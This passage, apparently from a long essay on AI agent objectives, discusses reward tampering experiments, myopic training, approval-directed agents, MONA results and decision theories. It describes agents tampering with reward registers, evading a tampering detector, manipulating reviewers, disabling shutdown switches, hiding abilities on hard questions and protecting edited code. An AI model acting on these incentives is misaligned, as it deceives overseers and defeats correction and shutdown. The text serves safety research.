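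To see why this helps, suppose the agent chooses between working, which the supervisor scores 1, and tampering, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to the score the register shows. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, the register shows 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper. Suppose it instead picks the action and the query independently, each with even odds. It then tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 to the average score for both queries. The register shows an average of 6 for queries about working and 5 for queries about tampering, so the agent learns to work.

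Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general, as long as tampering adds the same amount to every query's score. If tampering added 10 only to the scores for queries about tampering, those queries would average 5 and queries about work would average 1, so the agent would learn to tamper.

In the main test, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the register is ever off by more than 10. Uesato and colleagues tried Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each action, and policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

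| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
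| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel never learned from the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental bumping. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse. The detector had looked reliable beforehand because it caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

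Myopia alone made a large difference. Myopic agents whose utility functions were about the action they took didn't go looking for the blocks, but they grabbed any they came across while collecting apples. Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to prepare for later tampering, but not the incentive to tamper when a single step is enough.

The averages come from only two training runs per agent. The supervisor was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so it could estimate the long-term value of every action far more accurately than a person could. Still, the method doesn't rely on the supervisor recognising tampering, which is useful because recognition can fail badly, as the detector shows. The method is also close to the abstract reading, because the supervisor scores an option as named in the decision problem, while the agent carries out a separately drawn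 action.

### Side effects that the diagram leaves out

A causal diagram can rule out an incentive only if it includes every relevant arrow. The usual diagram for a chess program has moves, board positions and a result. A search over board positions can't produce a plan to shut down other programs, because no position describes one. In the AlphaZero story from the comments under Shah's post, however, the program benefits from filling the computer's memory, and the diagram has no arrow for that.

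The commenter who told the story compared it to an evolutionary algorithm that learned to create a game board so large that its competitors crashed trying to process it. The commenter thought AlphaZero would learn the effect more easily in variants where the neural network decides which branches to explore.

The commenter who first brought up chess programs took the story as evidence against reasoning about AI systems in terms of utility functions. Everything in the story depends on how one program and one operating system manage memory. A theorem about utility maximisers wouldn't lead anybody to examine memory management, and even a formal proof that the source code is correct doesn't cover the operating system beneath it. A programmer who did examine it could fix the problem by limiting the program's memory.

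That fix is easy for chess because the programmer supplies the whole world in which the program plans. Another participant doubted that the approach would work for goals such as maximising the number of diamonds in the physical universe, where nobody can list every position and move. An agent with such a goal has to learn its own model of the world, and that model may come to include the computer it runs on.

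## Does scoring only the output keep an agent from steering the future?

Evan Hubinger has suggested that an agent would have no reason to interfere with its own computer, or with the people who can switch it off, if its objective depended only on its output and ignored the output's effects. This would hold even if the agent's model of the world included the computer and those people. In his view, an objective over states of the world too easily produces an agent that steers the world, while an objective over the agent's own experience could lead it to gather resources and run simulations of itself having that experience. Hubinger thinks an agent that never considers how its output affects the world might be safe, such as a system that only tries to make the best prediction it can.

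### Why a short horizon isn't enough

Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay with a co-author, calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if its discount factor is zero. A more general definition starts from fₙ(i), the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward:

- **Strict myopia:** fₙ(i) is 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise.
- **Episodic myopia:** fₙ(i) is 1 if n and i belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise.
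- **Exponential discounting:** fₙ(i) = γ^(i − n) for the present reward and all later ones.

An agent is myopic in this general sense if the relative weights it gives the same future rewards change from one decision to another. Under exponential discounting these relative weights stay the same, since at every decision before step 11 the agent gives reward 12 γ times the weight of reward 11. A strictly myopic agent makes its tenth decision to maximise only reward 10 and its eleventh to maximise only reward 11, so there is no single quantity that the agent as a whole maximises.

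Even a strictly myopic program can steer the future within a single step. Suppose a program predicts whether a bank will survive the week and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction comes true. If it announces that the bank will fail, customers panic and the bank fails with probability 95%. If it announces that the bank will survive, the bank survives with probability 80%. A program with γ = 0 announces failure, because that prediction is more likely to come true and its reward counts toward the current step.

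The program's utility here depends on a consequence of its output. You could remove that dependence by scoring the prediction against what would have happened if nobody had read it. If the bank would then have had a 10% chance of failing, "survive" scores 0.9 and "fail" scores 0.1, whatever the customers do. Hubinger accepts that a system aiming at good predictions might still produce self-fulfilling ones, but this doesn't worry him much as long as the system isn't choosing among them to deceive anyone.

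A training method can be myopic without producing a system that reasons myopically. Myopic training adjusts each output using only that output's score, while "myopic cognition" describes how the trained system makes decisions. Hubinger wants myopic cognition, but admits that nobody has characterised it precisely. The essay illustrates the difficulty with a button that gives an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that refrains gives up reward now to avoid a larger loss later, and a deceptive system might make a similar trade by behaving well in training to gain influence afterwards.

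A myopic agent might still not press the button, though. For example, the −10 might go to every agent after step 1,000, and the agent might not know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, it has a purely myopic reason to leave the button alone. Or its goal might simply be never to press the button. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, as with Shah's twitching robot, so you can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it is myopic.

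### Any goal can become a score for outputs

An agent with a goal about the world behaves the same if somebody rewrites that goal as a score for its outputs. For a utility function V over complete futures w, the score is

U(a) = E[V(w) | h, a] = Σ P(w | h, a) · V(w), summed over all futures w.

Given the history h, U depends only on the action. But if V counts paperclips, U still favours actions that lead to everything being turned into paperclips.

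In chess, V could be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so that U(a) is the probability of winning after move a. Suppose a program can also send messages to its opponent:

| Output | Chance of winning | Share of grandmasters who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Take the bishop | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| Tell the opponent that his car is on fire | 0.70 | 0 |

Both columns score outputs, but a program that maximises the first score would send the message, while one that maximises the second would castle. The second score still benefits from foresight about winning, since grandmasters choose moves they expect to work. It only excludes routes to victory that grandmasters wouldn't take. If the program could output only legal moves, neither score would lead it to send the message, but that safety would come from the list of options, not the utility function.

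Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, points out that the conversion also works in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any score for actions. An agent that maximises M at every step behaves like a farsighted agent with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

If M is the chance of winning with the best play afterwards and γ = 1, this reward averages zero on every move before the last. On the last move, it equals the chance that the move wins, so the formula is back to rewarding the original goal.

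Alex Turner objected that this argument alone would prove too much, because the formula also produces a reward for random action scores, yet an agent that follows random scores has no tendency to seek power. Whether an action score is dangerous therefore depends on how it is computed. Turner also noted that the reward can't always depend on states alone.

### Hugh and Arthur

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which score actions by a person's judgement. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano later called these and similar systems, including ones that imitate people, "act-based agents" because they all act on a user's short-term preferences.

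*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* recounts Christiano's example of the preferences you might have when choosing a single chess move. They range from short-term to long-term: you might think that castling looks best, want to keep your bishop, want to win the game, want people to respect your research team, or want a fulfilling life. An act-based agent should stay near the start of that list, but it can still think hard. For example, AlphaZero's neural network suggests a move immediately, but AlphaZero may choose a different one after a long search. The later choice is closer to what Christiano means by a short-term preference "on reflection".

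Consequences still count in this scheme, because Hugh should give higher ratings to actions that he expects to turn out better. But Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, rather than pursuing those consequences by any means available. At chess, for example, he plays moves Hugh would think are good, even when Arthur could find better ones.

The scale of the ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 to a needless detour, driving across has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

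Christiano is optimistic mainly because he expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal about the world, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error. Christiano also thinks an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they would disapprove of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts this because a system that learns to predict human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in the wrong utility function, and kill the users.

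Critics have also asked whether Arthur is just another maximiser, and IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several versions of this doubt. Christiano answers that Arthur's internal reasoning could be approval-directed too. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings. Approval-direction has to stop at the lowest level, where a program copies data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. One critic replies that until somebody writes down the mathematics that replaces maximisation, the replacement may turn out to have the same problems. That complaint seems fair, because the proposal's safety depends so much on what the agent doesn't search for.

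### When does the reviewer give the rating?

Suppose a system can give a plain answer or a manipulative one. There are two ways to rate them:

| Who gives the rating | Plain answer | Manipulative answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, after reading the answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A judge whom the answer can't affect, beforehand | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first rating depends on a consequence of the answer, its effect on the reviewer, while the second depends on the output and on standards that the output can't change. A system that maximises the first rating manipulates the reviewer even if it is strictly myopic, whereas one that maximises the second gives the plain answer. In the second case, the judge may well consider consequences, for example by marking down an answer that would mislead people, but the system can't raise its score by changing the judge.

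One version of Arthur falls between the two. It learns to predict the rating that Hugh will enter for each option, including options it doesn't take. Suppose a reviewer who has been through the manipulation would rate the plain answer at 0.3. If Arthur expects with probability p that he will manipulate the reviewer, the predicted ratings are

plain: 0.6(1 − p) + 0.3p

manipulative: 0.2(1 − p) + 0.9p.

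The manipulative answer has the higher rating if p is above 0.4. Arthur's expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, because whichever answer he is confident he will give, honest or manipulative, has the higher rating. An agent that maximises the rating it actually receives compares 0.6 with 0.9 and always manipulates.

Christiano doesn't rely on this difference. He puts more weight on making each action too small to contain a whole attack, and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never took place. The decoupled approval experiments used a related idea, with the supervisor scoring one action while the agent carried out another.

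A 2026 essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, compares this with planning by the current reward function, which removes an agent's reason to tamper with that function. Similarly, if the present human judges the plans, "brainwash the human" gets a low score, even though the brainwashed human would have liked the result. The essay gives pride as an everyday example. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest would win Hugh's approval, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning is appalled by the trick, so Alex is less likely to go through with it.

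No real person could judge all of an AI's plans. Useful work would involve billions or trillions of evaluations, by the essay's estimate, so the system needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and the substitute may differ from him. Hugh also may not understand the plans, because a system inventing new technology may think in terms no human has used. A commenter added that an imagined judge gets no feedback when its approval drifts away from what is actually good. The essay doesn't claim to have a solution.

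Hubinger argues that perfect separation is impossible even with a real judge, because the judge has to learn something about an answer to rate it, and whatever he learns changes his mind in some way. Designers can only present the information in a less coercive form. Showing him less makes him worse at telling which answers are useful. The 0.2 in the table is based on the assumption that he can recognise manipulation from a description without being exposed to it.

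### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Ngo thinks that scoring actions before their effects are known makes training much harder. DeepMind could train its Go program AlphaGo with a simple programmed reward. He argues that requiring people to understand the merits of every move first would have delayed the program by years or decades. Similarly, when a system sends an email, a farsighted training method can give it 0 for now and reward it later, when a reply shows whether the email was any good, while a myopic one has to set the reward immediately.

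Rohin Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. For shorter tasks, the overseer can watch the whole sequence and then rate each action. Ngo calls this "semi-myopia" and accepts that it costs less. It also makes manipulation possible again. If ten actions together convince the overseer that the final result is wonderful, he will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce each of them.

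Ngo's other main argument is that accurate approval already contains the long-term planning that myopia was supposed to remove. Suppose a system writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished novel would contain persuasive propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest. If he predicts it in enough detail to know that the book will sell, he reads the propaganda in his own prediction, and it may persuade him. If his predictions are too vague for that, Ngo thinks they are also too vague to supervise something like building a rocket, where the exact bolts matter months later.

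This argument is strongest for tasks that nobody can split into parts with recognisable merits of their own. A supervisor could also refuse to approve anything he can't explain without reading the propaganda, but he would then reject some good novels.

Shah agrees with Ngo that myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition. He still defends myopic training because he thinks small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval probably won't. In a well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person rating its actions wouldn't have approved of this.

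The two then considered a system that collects berries. Ngo argued that if a supervisor approves of whatever he expects to lead to more berries, the system will learn to gain power, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would see it trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo replied that a supervisor who can notice that could also reduce the reward for it. Turner thought approval would produce a dangerous policy only if many separate judgements fit together, but Ngo didn't regard them as separate, because they all depend on the same prediction about berries.

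This depends largely on how the supervisor rates an action. If he only estimates how many berries it will yield, his approval is the U(a) of the conversion formula and has the same problems. Shah believes people often judge acts in other ways, as when they reject killing one person for organs that would save five. Such judgements are closer to the output-only objective that Hubinger had in mind.

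Hubinger raised imitation as a case that Ngo's argument doesn't cover. In "imitative amplification", a system learns to copy the answers that a person would give with help from copies of the system. Its score is the distance between its answer and the person's, so nobody evaluates the effects of its answer. A commenter objected that a system that myopically imitates a farsighted learner differs little from the learner itself. Hubinger thinks the internal difference matters. For example, an imitator would copy the learner's odd habits, while an agent that wanted the learner's reward would drop them. Ngo doubts that imitation can compete with other methods.

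### Approval in a small grid

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested agents that optimise over a short horizon while an overseer who looks further ahead rates their actions. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, describes one of their three test environments and tries less reliable overseers in it. In this 4 × 4 grid, the agent delivers an object to the right place while a camera monitors it. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it avoids a penalty and can score twice.

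| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent confirmation. The third comes from Heath's own runs. His learned overseer used one model to predict the probability of intended behaviour and another to predict the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

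The agent in the third row mostly failed to do anything useful. That may have little to do with the overseer's quality, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, since an agent that can barely complete the task may not have found the exploit yet.

The ideal overseer succeeds partly because it doesn't rate actions by the faulty reward. If it approved of blocking the camera to the extent that this raised the later score, the short horizon would make no difference, as Ngo's conversion implies. *MONA* similarly conjectures that protection weakens as approval depends more on the outcomes the agent actually achieves, until the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

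### Shutdown, and how much fits into one step

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that an agent that maximises its total approval over time will avoid shutdown to collect more approval later. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, a typical answer earns 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the agent accepts shutdown, it gets a rating of 1 and then nothing. If it disables the switch, it gets 0 for that step and 0.6 at every later step, for a discounted total of 59.4. Since 0 is already the lowest rating, no rating on the scale can deter it. With γ = 0, the agent counts only the immediate rating, so it accepts shutdown.

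This is the same incentive that led the twitching robot to guard itself. An agent that can't influence its judge has no reason to try to manipulate it, but it still has a reason to keep receiving ratings.

Setting γ to 0 removes this reason, but Xu and Hubinger warn that a myopic agent that reasons about consequences would take over the world if it could do so fast enough. A step might be one keystroke, or it might be an answer containing a program that somebody runs for a month. If the reviewer rates the answer at the end of that month, a myopic agent can gain by writing a program that deceives the reviewer before then. Hubinger's more direct example is an agent that alters the overseer's brain chemistry.

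Smaller steps make it harder to fit such an attack into one action, as Christiano suggested, and they also make each action harder to judge. A reviewer can recognise a malicious program after reading all of it, but would struggle to do so from its first line. To rate that line properly, he has to predict what the system will write next.

### Caring only about the quality of the work

Recent arguments for agents with preferences over actions start from the claim that an AI can maximise a utility function without wanting to control the world. One uses the example of a trading system. Let A be an agent that cares only about profit. A second agent gets utility 1 for doing whatever A would do, and 0 otherwise. It would be exactly as competitive as A and, by the conversion argument, exactly as ruthless. A third agent gets 1 for copying A when A's choice is legal, and 1 for making no trades when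 it isn't. Only the third agent's goal differs from A's in a way that matters to the people around it, and it loses whatever profit A would have made illegally.

Another part of the argument is that companies will want such limits. Few would deploy an agent that might lose all their digital resources, and a coding system with roughly human abilities could perform just as well if it cared only about the quality of its code.

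"Quality" can still refer to the output or to its effects. A function's text determines whether it sorts every list correctly, and a proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone does with it. An agent can aim at that kind of quality without caring about anything that happens later. The quality of a speech depends much more on the audience. Ngo notes that it is easier to judge a speech after seeing how people react, and a business idea after somebody has tried it. He concedes that his objections are weaker for systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. Output-only objectives should therefore reduce capability least in programming and mathematics, and much more in management or persuasion.

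Such agents can also be hard to train. A trading firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One fallback is to train an unrestricted agent, then train a second one to imitate it except where the first breaks a rule. This might roughly double the cost, which is acceptable on this argument, but the first agent must be safe enough to build and study.

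Yudkowsky's objection, as other participants in these debates present it, is that the ability to solve hard problems is deeply connected to the habit of planning ahead. If a task can be done only by thinking about distant consequences, any system that does it must think about them somehow, even if we call it an imitator. The defenders can reply that a system may reason about consequences to answer a question without choosing its answer to bring those consequences about. For example, a chess program asked for the move most likely to lose has to search just as far ahead as one that plays to win.

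Behaviour seldom reveals what an agent values, so behavioural tests can't establish whether a system cares about good code or about what it will gain by writing good code. The advocates of action preferences admit this. They consider such tests good enough for current language models but inadequate for much more capable systems, and hope that researchers will learn to read a system's preferences from its internal workings.

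## Can a program choose its output as a mathematical object?

In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take both box A and box B, or only box B. Box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

People who take only box B usually do it for the money, because the predictor fills box B for people who don't take both boxes. They would take both if the predictor's accuracy fell below 50.05%. A woman who wanted to be someone who takes only box B as an end in itself would leave box A behind even if the predictor guessed at random. An agent on the abstract reading resembles her, because it "wants" to be a program whose formal output scores highly, whatever that output brings about.

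A person can leave a box behind by not picking it up, but a program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. It isn't obvious how a program that is part of the world, and may know its own code, could choose such a fact.

### Choosing an event or an output

Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academics, treats a choice as one physical event and evaluates it by what it would cause. Box B is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now changes that. Taking both boxes therefore earns $1,000 more than taking only box B, however likely box B is to be full. A causal agent takes both, but the predictor predicts this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

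Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. A good predictor works out what that function returns, so the prediction changes along with the choice in the scenarios the agent compares:

- If the function returns "one box", the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- If it returns "both boxes", the agent expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

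Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both take a model of the world, set one variable by hand and work out what follows. CDT sets the physical act, while FDT sets the decision function's output, which determines both the act and the prediction of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but if one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too.

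Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), uses the same idea. The agent is a program S, and it views the universe as a larger program that calls S in one or more places. The agent's choice of output for an input determines what happens wherever the larger program calls S, or any logically equivalent program, with that input.

In one of Dai's examples, the agent has $100 and somebody tosses a coin. On heads, he asks for the $100. On tails, he pays the agent $10,000 if he predicts that it would have handed over the money on heads. If his predictions are reliable, an agent that pays on heads ends up with $5,050 on average, and one that refuses ends up with $100. Under UDT, the agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when paying can only lose it money.

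Many philosophers reject this kind of advice. In an example from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you must take either the left box, which contains a live bomb, or the right box, which costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to take the left box anyway, because agents whose function returns "left" almost never find a bomb there.

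Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agent values. A person with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer even under CDT. Similarly, a woman who values leaving box A behind for its own sake will take one box under CDT if leaving it is worth more than $1,000 to her.

### Three copies of one program

FDT and UDT are theories about how to choose, and they don't specify what the agent values. Suppose three machines run the same program on the same input, and the program returns 0 or 1. Each machine stores the result in a memory cell, but a fault in the third machine makes its cell hold the opposite value.

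| | Program returns 1 | Program returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal output | 1 | 0 |
| Cell in machine 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell in machine 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell in machine 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cells that hold a 1 | 2 | 1 |

On the physical reading, each copy might value the number of cells that hold a 1. Suppose also that no copy knows which machine it is on, and that returning a 1 costs a copy 0.5 in energy. (It doesn't care about the energy the others use.)

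A copy that uses causal decision theory considers only its own cell. Returning 1 raises the chance that this cell holds a 1 from 1/3 to 2/3, but that is worth less than the 0.5 utility the copy loses by returning 1, so it returns 0. All three copies reason this way, and each ends up with a utility of 1. Under functional decision theory (FDT), as Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent compares scenarios in which all the copies' outputs change together. Returning 1 is then worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and returning 0 is worth 1, so the copies return 1.

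The FDT agent does better, but it cares about hardware as much as the causal agent does. Repairing machine 3 would add 1 to its utility, so it has a reason to repair that machine and look after the other two. An agent can therefore choose its output as a mathematical object and still value only physical records.

On the abstract reading, ignoring the energy cost, utility is 1 if the program returns 1 for this input and 0 otherwise. The formal output is the same on all three machines, so the fault in machine 3 doesn't matter. Returning 1 gives a utility of 1, not 3, because there is only one function, however many machines run it.

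A causal agent that models itself as part of the world has no reason to return 1 here. It evaluates its physical act by what the act would cause, and the act doesn't cause the function to have one output rather than another, so both options get the same utility. An FDT agent returns 1. The problem doesn't arise in an MDP, where the action in the model is the formal output. If the model includes the agent's own hardware, the abstract reading affects behaviour only if the agent treats its choice as determining what the function returns, or doesn't consider what its choice would cause.

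### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning about your own output can go wrong even in very simple situations. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that wants only money and can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what it would get. It takes the $10 by default, but it takes the $5 if it finds a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

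With enough time to search, the agent always finds such a proof:

1. Suppose a proof exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true.
3. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
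4. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
5. A proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

More thinking doesn't help, and uncertainty about the hardware often doesn't either. For example, an agent may know that it always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects going right to end badly, because it would only go right if it were malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. Making the agent occasionally take every option can teach it what each one actually leads to, provided it plays similar games often enough.

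In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a version of UDT that avoids the trap when it reasons about itself. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first option that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it wouldn't return some option, it could also prove that this option leads to the best outcome, because a false premise implies anything. It would then return that option, contradicting the first proof. So as long as its logic is consistent, it can never prove that it won't return a particular option. However, the method needs unlimited computing power, and it has trouble with chance events because it looks for proofs of definite outcomes.

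The simplest agents on the abstract reading avoid these problems. A program that looks up the scores of 0 and 1 and returns the higher-scoring option doesn't need to prove anything about itself, because u(1) is the same number whether or not the program returns 1. Similarly, a chess program that picks the move most grandmasters would choose has to predict what grandmasters would do, but doesn't need to predict its own choice. The problems can arise again if the score depends on how a predictor or another copy responds, or if the program has to reason about its own later outputs.

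### Whose output counts after a rewrite?

If somebody edits an agent's code, the machine runs a different function. The utility function could refer to the original function or to whichever function the machine runs. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* draws this distinction for the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" in FDT. Suppose a program would return 0 for tomorrow's input, an output of 1 would have utility 1, and an edit today would make the machine return 1.

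| What the utility function refers to | Utility without the edit | Utility with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The original function | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever function the machine runs | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the agent has no reason to edit itself or to stop others from editing it, but in the second, a farsighted agent has a reason to make the edit and then guard the new code. Which function a machine runs is a fact about its hardware, so the second case brings back much of the physical reading.

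Referring to the original function causes a different problem, because that function returns the same output for a given input in every possible world. All possible worlds therefore get the same utility, and to prefer one output, the agent has to compare its situation with a mathematically impossible one. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory theory of such comparisons. Schwarz adds that mathematicians accept any conclusion that follows from a false supposition. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

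Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true or false. Kocurek similarly points out that the supposition involves nothing impossible if "the agent's decision algorithm" means whichever one the agent uses. He thinks this is enough for most people, who don't know their own algorithm. But an AI that can read its source code may be certain which function it runs, and may then need to compare what would happen if that function returned different outputs, even though only one is mathematically possible. Kocurek thinks this problem is solvable, perhaps by treating such suppositions as changes in what the words mean.

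Letting the utility function refer to whichever function the machine runs makes the choice easier to understand, but it gives the agent a reason to protect its code.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) recasts FDT as a search in which the agent tries every possible policy program in a computable model of the environment and picks the one with the highest utility. A machine could run another program without contradiction, but Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant and found that it doesn't remove the difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor in the model has to respond as if the agent's own function behaved like the candidate program, so somebody still has to specify which parts of the environment change along with the program.

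### When does a machine run a program?

Finding every copy of a program is hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if an opponent had written it in another programming language or disguised it. An opponent's action might also match the agent's only 80% of the time.

An agent that values one function's output doesn't have to count copies of the program. If its utility instead rose by 1 for each machine that runs the program and returns a 1, it would have to count them and would have a reason to start more. In the three-machine example, it would first need to know whether machine 3 counts as running the program.

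MacAskill doubts that such questions have a factual answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or the minus sign may mean "positive" in that country. Which algorithm it runs depends on how you interpret the display. Machine 3 is a similar case, because its cell always holds the opposite of what the program returns. You can call the machine faulty, or you can say that it writes 1 as "0" and works perfectly. (If the cell flipped at random, no relabelling would help.)

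Programs are abstract, and Schweizer notes that no way to physically implement one is privileged. Physical versions of the same program share only a structure. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this makes computation trivial, because almost anything has the right structure under some labelling. Suppose a run of a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, and a stone warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. If you label the first and third temperatures A and the others B, the stone has gone through the same run.

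David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a machine runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received another input. The stone fails this condition because it warms up in the same way whatever the input. Chalmers also required the separate parts of a program's state to match separate parts of the machine.

These conditions rule out the stone, but the foreign calculator meets them under both interpretations of the minus sign. A designer can remove this ambiguity by fixing an interpretation in advance. That is much like specifying which voltage counts as a 1, so an agent that counts copies needs the same kind of detail in its specification as one that values a memory cell.

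### Agents that value their own decision function

A person who wants to be someone who never takes both boxes cares about a disposition, which covers situations she may never face. The structural agents of *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* are similar, since they score a whole decision function and follow the best one. Xu and Hubinger separate what an agent values from how it chooses, which gives four combinations:

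| How the agent chooses | Values results in the world | Values its own decision function |
|---|---|---|
| Picks actions for their effects | Paperclip maximiser | May rewrite its own code, and would take over the world to secure the result unless it is myopic |
| Picks a whole decision function | UDT agent | Purely structural agent |

One of their purely structural agents tries to answer questions the way a person would with help from copies of the system. Its utility depends on how close its decision function comes to that target on average, which requires an assumption about how often each question comes up. People adapt their questions to the system, just as what you type into Google depends on what Google can do, and this complicates the obvious choice of using the questions people are likely to ask.

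Suppose the agent can score 0.95 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, and that half of the questions people ask it are hard as long as it does its best. If it instead scores 0.2 on the hard ones, people mostly stop asking them.

| Decision function | Share of hard questions | Average over questions received | Average over a fixed half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best | 50% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
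| Bungles hard questions | 5% | 0.913 | 0.575 |

If the average covers the questions the agent receives, the agent does better by hiding its abilities. Using a fixed mix of questions removes this incentive, and so does judging each function by its worst answer. If the scores are added instead of averaged, the agent also has a reason to attract more questions.

Xu and Hubinger call this the input distribution problem. They think it arises only when an agent sees itself as controlling its other instances, as UDT agents do, because a single answer can't change the question that came before it. They propose an agent that treats the question in front of it as certain and cares only about its answer to that question. However, this agent's utility function can have the same mathematical form as an ordinary one over internal states and actions, and an ordinary one lacks many of the safety properties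 they want. They say they are still confused about what this implies.

A structural agent's utility also depends on what it counts as part of itself. If it counts only the program on machine 3, the output is 1. If it also counts the memory cell, the output is 0, and repairing the cell becomes a way to improve the decision function. The agent could also include the other machines, the building and the people who read the results. Xu and Hubinger worry about the extreme case, in which the agent regards itself as the whole universe and ends up valuing states of the world.

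They add that such an agent might also treat "become a different type of agent" as an available action. A designer could try to prevent this by writing the original source code into the utility function. The utility would then depend on what that code returns, a mathematical fact that no edit to the machine can change.

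## Which reading fits the AI systems trained today?

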